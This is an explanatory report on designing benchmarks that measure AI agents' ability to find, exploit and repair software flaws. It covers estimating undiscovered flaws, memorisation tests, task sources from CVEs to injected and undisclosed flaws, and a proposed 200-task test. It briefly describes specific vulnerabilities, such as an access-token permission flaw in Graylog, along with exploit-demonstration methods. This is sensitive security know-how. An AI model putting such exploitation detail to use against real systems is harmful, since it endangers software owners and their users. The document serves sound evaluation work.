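In the earlier example, AI tools find 600 flaws and people find 100, with 60 found by both. People found a tenth of the flaws that the AI tools found, so they probably found about a tenth of all flaws, which puts the total at about 1,000. When the overlap is small, statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 994 here and still gives an estimate if the overlap is zero.

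*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the idea's use in software to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found in a software design as a separate capture. They tried it on 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could not check whether the estimates were right.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a flaw found in one is no more or less likely to turn up in the other. This is doubtful for software, because some flaws are easy for anyone to find. If the people in the example had found 90 of the AI tools' flaws instead of 60, the estimated total would be 667, leaving 57 undiscovered. But 390 would be undiscovered if the true total were still 1,000.

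HoF-Bench provides a check because its total of 95 flaws is known. If its ten models had found flaws independently, each at its own overall rate, the expected number missed by all ten would be about 0.03, and the expected number found by all ten about 0.2. The actual numbers were 11 and 21. Someone who assumed independence and saw only the 84 flaws that at least one model found would conclude that almost none remained. The models all ran in the same scanner, so the findings of an AI tool and a human expert might overlap less, but two AI tools probably miss many of the same flaws.

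Searches can also overlap less than chance would predict. Fuzzers and human researchers tend to find different kinds of flaws, and some researchers moved to other companies' code after Project Glasswing began. Both make the estimated total too high. So do false findings, which can't match anything in the other list. If only 80% of the AI tools' findings are real flaws, counting all of them inflates the estimate by a quarter. The estimate also rises when nobody notices that two descriptions refer to the same flaw.

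*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a more controlled version, in which a security team finds flaws in a company's code but leaves them unfixed to see how many of them a second team finds. The company can choose teams that use different methods and keep them from sharing results. The estimate applies only to the code as tested, and it may soon be out of date if developers add flaws quickly.

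Even a good design estimates only the number of flaws that the two searches had some chance of finding. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, sees no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. If that is right, all software together may have no meaningful total to estimate. For a fixed program and two similar AI tools, the estimate is still useful as a rough minimum, since shared blind spots usually make it too low. After removing false findings and duplicates, a builder could use it to choose the smallest plausible value of $u$.

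## Adding flaws that the records lack

Weighting tasks cannot make up for flaws that a test doesn't contain, so a builder who wants to cover those flaws needs more tasks. The easiest source is more public CVEs, but the fix, and often a description of the attack, may be in a model's training data or available through a web search. Every CVE also describes a flaw that someone's methods could already find, so success on more of them is weak evidence about the flaws those methods miss.

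### How much models remember

The usual test for memorisation compares a model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. *CyberGym* applies this test to four models. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) applies it to two settings of an AI system that reproduces Linux kernel flaws.

| Test | Model or setting | Success before cut-off | Success after cut-off |
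|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| CyberGym | o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |
| Patch-to-PoC | Medium | 48.3% of 58 | 45.2% of 42 |
| Patch-to-PoC | XHigh | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a large effect. At the XHigh setting, the true difference could plausibly range from 14 points in favour of the newer flaws to 26 points in favour of the older ones. For GPT-4.1, the drop could be as large as eight points, which is most of its score. The weakest models scored too low to show a large effect. Since o4-mini solved only 2.4% of the older tasks, memory cannot have added more than 2.4 points to its score.

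Even a precise gap of zero between scores on old and new flaws would not rule out memorization. If memorization adds ten points on old flaws and the new flaws happen to be ten points easier, the two effects cancel. CVE dates are also unreliable, because a fix is usually public before its CVE. A model's training data may therefore include the fixes for some of the "new" flaws.

Models can also do better on older flaws without having memorized them. Luo and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested did worse on LiveCVEBench flaws published after the model's release. They attribute this mainly to the models' familiarity with the projects. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on the older flaws and 10.3 on the newer ones.

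A better test gives the model the same flaw with the product's identity shown and with it hidden. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, did this with AnonVul, a set of 132 business-logic flaws in real applications. They removed product names, versions and other identifying details from the code and the running program, so that the log-management tool Graylog, for example, became "operations-console". They then restored the identities of 20 applications and ran six agents on both versions, with and without access to the source code. The agents succeeded in 21% of 240 attempts on the anonymous versions and 41% on the named ones.

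That is a large effect, although one program, Copyparty, accounts for 10 of the 47 additional successes. Memory of particular flaws explains only part of it. The agent mentioned a known or suspected flaw in the product in 24% of the attempts on named applications, and in others it used general knowledge, such as how the product's interface works. A company testing a model on a well-known open-source program should probably leave the name in, because a model used in practice will have the name too. The score with names removed is a better guide for private code.

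Renaming may not remove every clue. In *RustMizan* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models on the flaws used in the test and then altered the code. Mild alterations reduced the inflated scores for locating the vulnerable lines by up to 71.2 points, but the contaminated Qwen models still did well at deciding whether code was vulnerable.

Contamination also affects tests of ordinary bug repair. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found over 85% of the source projects for six such benchmarks in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code. When they removed probably contaminated tasks from two well-known benchmarks, the top systems' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The reduction shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems. However, the method mostly keeps tasks whose original fix has since disappeared from the project,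 and these may be harder for other reasons.

Other checks cover only part of the problem. *MobileCybench* (2026) reports that agents looked up a public advisory in four of 124 successful runs, though ten of the 124 had no transcript to check. That count doesn't measure what the models already knew. *VEX-Bench* (2026) reports that asking models to complete text from the test's source material gave no meaningful evidence of memorisation, but a model can remember where a flaw is without being able to recite the text.

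### Bugs without a CVE

A benchmark builder can add silently fixed flaws and OSS-Fuzz bugs that never received a CVE. This removes the bias that comes from software makers and numbering authorities deciding which flaws deserve one. These flaws also have no CVE description for a model to have memorised, though their fixes are still public.

OSS-Fuzz bugs are easy to add, but most would be more memory errors in C and C++. Silently fixed flaws are more varied but much harder to find. The Linux kernel has over 1.4 million commits, and its developers had announced 9,981 CVEs by the end of 2025. Even if each CVE had its own fixing commit, fewer than one commit in a hundred would be a known security fix.

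*Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) tested AI systems on the easier problem of finding the fix for a flaw that already has a CVE. F1 was up to 95% higher when the other commits were a random sample than when they were the most similar ones in the project. Over 85% of its agent's errors came from superficial resemblance between a commit and the CVE, or from misunderstanding the flaw's cause. Someone looking for silent fixes has no CVE description to compare with, so an expert needs to reproduce each candidate. The flaws that pass this check will tend to be those whose effects are easy to demonstrate.

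### Bug-bounty reports

Bug-bounty reports are another source of flaws without a CVE, and payment suggests that the organisation considered the flaw real and worth fixing. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) built tests from 40 paid reports in 25 systems, with awards from $10 to $30,485. The flaws cover nine of the ten categories in OWASP's ranking of web application risks.

Each flaw is used for three tasks. With up to three attempts, the best agents in 2025 found 12.5% of the flaws without a hint, exploited 67.5% from a description, and repaired 90%. One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another organisation's project. The grader runs the agent's attack on the original system and on a repaired copy, and the attack should delete the project only on the original.

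Bounty hunters work for money, so these reports favour software whose owners pay and flaws that are quick to demonstrate. BountyBench also uses only public reports on open-source code, so models may have been trained on the answers. Its dollar figures are a poor substitute for a success rate because a few large awards can dominate the total. An agent that repaired 36 of the 40 flaws was credited with $14,422, less than half the largest single award.

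The work is also labor-intensive. Reports often leave out steps, and the team had to set up servers and databases by hand, write an attack for every flaw, and sometimes write the fix.

### Newly disclosed flaws

Using only flaws whose fixes became public after a model's training cut-off removes most of the risk that the model has memorised them, as long as the agent has no internet access during the test. But the sample will have whatever mix of flaws people disclosed in the few months after the cut-off, and it will be too old for the next generation of models.

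There may also be very few suitable flaws. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) reports that only three of the test's CVEs came after any model's known cut-off. *JavaVulBench* (2026) describes a more flexible approach that keeps one large set of CVEs in use and also scores each model separately on those published after its own cut-off. This makes good use of the tasks, but the separate scores cover different flaws for models with different cut-offs.

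Automation makes it easier to refresh a test. Luo and colleagues' CVE-Factory takes an average of 48 minutes to turn a CVE into a task, far less than an expert needs, though people still have to check the results.

### Flaws not yet disclosed

A researcher who has just found a flaw can use it to test models while the software's maker prepares a fix. No model can have read about it, and nobody has yet decided whether it deserves a CVE. CyberGym, for example, found 34 previously unknown flaws.

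The finder's methods still determine which flaws are available to add. On 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, agents running on GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws. Agents running on GPT-5 found 22, including four of those seven, so GPT-5 would have scored 57% on a test made from GPT-4.1's discoveries. It scored 22% on CyberGym's ordinary tasks, even with a description of each flaw. Seven flaws are a very small sample, but the difference fits the expectation that AI-found flaws are unusually easy for other AI systems.

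Tasks built from newly found, undisclosed flaws need little extra expert work, because the finder already has a working proof of concept. But they last only weeks or months, and a leak could help attackers. The builder should report each flaw at once rather than delay disclosure to prolong the test, and should run the test only with model providers that agree not to keep the data.

### CWE-bench's injected flaws

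A benchmark builder can also insert new flaws into existing software. This lets the builder control the mix of languages and flaw types, and the new flaws have no published fix. The 10 November 2026 version of CWE-bench has 250 tasks made this way, covering 185 flaw types and eight languages.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built each task by injecting new flaws into an open-source project with a real CVE. The agent receives the code and a description of what the system must protect against, but not the flaw type, the location or the number of places that need fixing. It has an hour to find and repair the flaws, without internet access. The repair must block the researchers' attacks and keep the software's existing functions working.

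The team published 100 tasks and held back 150. It ran eleven agents four times on each task. The single-attempt rates in this table are averages over the four runs.

| Model | All tasks, single attempt | All tasks, any of four | Public, single attempt | Held out, single attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 67.2% | 67.0% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | 64.8% | 67.0% | $2.73 |
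| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | 67.8% | 63.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 63.8% | 64.5% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 57.0% | 58.0% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | 71.2% | 55.5% | 54.2% | $2.97 |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 44.2% | $0.43 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 45.6% | 60.4% | 46.2% | 45.2% | $0.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.4% | 64.8% | 45.0% | 45.7% | $2.06 |
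| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 64.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% | $0.96 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | 44.0% | 40.7% | $0.58 |

The public and held-out scores differ by 2.7 points on average, ignoring direction. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the held-out ones, and the gaps nearly cancel. The public tasks were new too, so these results are not evidence that models resist memorisation. They are a useful baseline, though, because if later models do much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, leaked answers will be a likely reason.

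The leading agent varies by programming language and class of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on C and C++, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Java, while Muse Wonder leads on Go and ties with GPT-6 Astra on Python. Across the benchmark's ten broad classes of flaw, Opus 5.5 and Astra each lead three, Gemini 4 Argon leads two, Muse Wonder leads one, and Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie on one. Some of these leads could be due to chance, since the four agents are within three points of each other overall and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks.

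The tasks cover so many flaw types that each type has only 1.4 tasks on average, which is little evidence about any one of them. The team also chose the mix of types, so the overall score doesn't estimate a success rate for any natural population of flaws. Because the new flaws were injected into existing projects, a model that remembers the original code might notice which lines look different, an advantage it wouldn't have when reviewing private software. The team checked that the published fix for the project's original CVE does not pass, but this doesn't rule out a model recognizing the altered lines.

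Running four attempts at every task with Opus 5.5 costs about $1,850. Building the tasks took much more effort, including testing the graders with panels of AI judges and having a human review every task.

### Do injected flaws resemble natural ones?

Older methods of injecting flaws produced poor imitations of real ones. LAVA, a widely used tool, finds input bytes that have little effect on what a program does, then inserts a memory error that occurs when those bytes have a particular value. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) questioned how closely this pattern resembles bugs in real software.

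In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with injected bugs, using over 80 years of processor time. In the 16 programs taken from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 injected bugs. Three of the original programs also had a total of 50 natural bugs with CVEs, and the fuzzers found none of them. Most of the injected bugs were close to code that the program runs on almost any input, while the natural ones were further away. A newer version of LAVA made the injected bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than the natural ones.

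These results show that a realistic program can contain unrealistic flaws. They aren't evidence that CWE-bench is too easy, because they concern fuzzers and mostly machine-made bugs.

DARPA, a US defence research agency, used a more careful method for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers added 63 flaws to open-source C and Java projects. To avoid contamination, they wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaws covered 34 types, including command injection and path traversal as well as memory errors.

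Flaws modelled on past ones should have more natural causes than LAVA's, but they repeat the biases of the records they are based on. The way organisers insert a flaw can also reveal it. In challenges where teams examined a code change, the changes with planted flaws had at most 1,407 lines, while those without had at least 3,200. A system that learned this pattern could have used the size of a change to guess whether it contained a planted flaw.

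Eight of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaw, leaving only unknown natural ones to find. To check whether planted flaws are realistic, a builder could put planted and natural flaws in the same projects, matched by type and code size, and compare several models' success rates on each. Checking that the models rank in the same order on both kinds would be even more important.

### Business-logic flaws

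Business-logic flaws, which crash-based tests miss, are common in recent public advisories. Tencent Technical Engineering's *AI Era Vulnerability Benchmark Revamp* classifies 3,632 high-severity GitHub advisories and puts the share of business-logic flaws at 25.7% in 2025 and 34.9% in the first four months of 2026. Tencent suggests that the share rose because AI coding assistants now avoid many classic mistakes but lack information about a project's own rules. Better detection or GitHub's recent changes to how it handles advisories could also explain the rise.

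*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 184 of these advisories from 23 popular projects, all dated November 2025 or later to reduce the risk of memorisation. For each advisory, reviewers marked where an attacker's request enters the program, where the harm occurs and the path between them, marking 408 paths in total. On the 31 advisories with the longest paths, the best agent located seven.

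VulnGym gives the agent the advisory's title and description, so it measures how well a model can trace a known flaw through a large codebase rather than how well it can discover one. The benchmark's selection also raises the share of business-logic flaws to 71.2%, about twice their share of severe advisories in early 2026, according to a blog post titled *VulnGym* (2026).

AnonVul is closer to a test of discovery because the agent receives no description of the flaw. The agent gets a user account, a task, 20 minutes and a $5 budget to find it. In Graylog, for example, an ordinary user could create an access token for an administrator because the program checked the permissions of the wrong account. A successful request looks like any other, so the grader checks who made it and whose token the program returned.

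The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of attempts. The most common reason for failure, at 35%, was not working out the rule that the program should enforce. More time helped little. On ten flaws that no agent had found, agents were given an hour and $50 per attempt. Only eight of these 160 attempts succeeded, although safety filters blocked 21, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra.

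AnonVul's score counts only the recorded flaw, so GPT-5.4 failed one task despite reporting four genuine defects. Because the benchmark uses open-source applications with public advisories, it also cannot represent the logic of software that a company writes for itself.

### Expert audits and false alarms

In a full audit, experts search a codebase and record every flaw they find, whether or not anyone has reported it. This removes most of the biases of public records and lets evaluators count false alarms. A finding that matches no known flaw is then more likely to be wrong, though a reviewer still has to check it. The audit is itself biased towards the flaws experts notice in the time available.

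Some existing tests do part of this. *RealVuln* (2026) uses 26 hand-labelled Python projects and includes 120 "traps", pieces of safe code that a crude tool would flag. Remembering that a file contains a flaw does not help a model avoid a trap in the same file. But the projects are public, and the traps cover only mistakes that the builders thought of.

In its private test of 910 flaws, the security company depthfirst instead counts false alarms only in files that contain a known flaw, belong to a popular project and have had no further reports for nine months (*Introducing dfbench v1*, 2026). It assumes that other researchers would probably have found any remaining flaws by then. Human reviewers checked the findings that matched no known flaw, and their corrections changed the share of correct findings by less than five percentage points.

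This method takes less work than a full audit, but it measures false alarms only in code that others have already searched thoroughly. In these tests, models that found more of the known flaws also tended to raise more false alarms. A buyer who saw only how many known flaws each model found could choose a tool whose false alarms waste much of their reviewers' time.

depthfirst also removed any task in which a model cited a CVE number or named the flaw without reading the file that caused it. This catches obvious memorisation, but a model can remember an answer and still open the right file first.

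### Purpose-built networks

Simulated networks, such as those the UK's AI Security Institute uses, include weaknesses outside the code, which even a perfect set of code flaws would leave out. But the results depend on the designers' choices and may not apply to a real company's network. Building a simulated network also takes a lot of work and may produce only one result, because the steps of an attack depend on each other. It is best to report network results separately rather than count each step as another flaw.

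### A mixed test of 200 tasks

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well its models find flaws in server software, including private code. In every task, the agent receives the source code, a running copy and a description of what the software should protect. It gets no hint about the flaw and no internet access, and it has to demonstrate an attack. The test could combine these sources:

| Source | Tasks | Of these, permission or business-logic flaws | Published | Held back | Expert hours |
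|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older public CVEs | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Silent fixes and other bugs without a CVE | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 375 |
| Bug-bounty reports | 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 300 |
| Newly disclosed flaws | 35 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 350 |
| Injected flaws | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Flaws not yet disclosed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Expert audits of private code | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 60 | 140 | 2,875 |

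The hours are planning guesses and total nearly two years of work for one person. They are based on 10 hours for each public CVE or newly disclosed flaw, 15 for each silent fix or bounty report, 12 for each injected flaw and 5 for each undisclosed flaw. The audits cover six small services with about 150 functions each. Two teams work independently and spend half an hour on each function. If they find fewer than 30 flaws, the laboratory should accept a smaller test rather than add easier tasks to make up the number.

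Using the private services requires their owners' permission. The owners can fix the flaws immediately, while the test keeps the old version of the code. No other project should supply more than three tasks, so that familiarity with one program has little effect on the score.

The older CVEs serve mainly to measure how much the model relies on memory. The laboratory makes an anonymous version of each and runs the model on both versions. If the model solves six flaws only in the named version and none only in the anonymous version, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Comparing the 30 older flaws with the 35 new ones would be much less informative, because the difference in solve rates would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

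To count false alarms on the six audited services, reviewers check every finding that neither audit team had recorded, without knowing which model produced it. The laboratory then reports the number of false alarms per service and adds any newly confirmed flaws to the list for later runs.

With each new generation of models, the laboratory replaces the newly disclosed flaws and publishes the old ones. Undisclosed flaws leave the held-out set as soon as they become public. The 30 held-out injected flaws and the audited code stay the same, so the laboratory can compare models over time. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each held-out task at the start, which lets outsiders check later that nobody changed the task.

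The published material should include the 60 open tasks with their graders, the reasons for rejecting candidates, and the number of held-out tasks by source, language and flaw type. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) recommends also reporting the exact prompts, the agent's tools and network access, how the builders cleaned the source code, and what counts as success. Attempts blocked by a safety filter need their own column, because they don't show whether the model could have found the flaw.

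The laboratory should report a separate score for each source before combining the scores with weights for its target. With 35 newly disclosed flaws, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points, and with 20 bounty reports the margin is about 22 points. A small difference between sources therefore doesn't show that a model is better at one kind of task. If one model scores higher than another on the new flaws, the injected flaws and the private code, the laboratory can be more confident that the ranking doesn't depend on how it collected the tasks.
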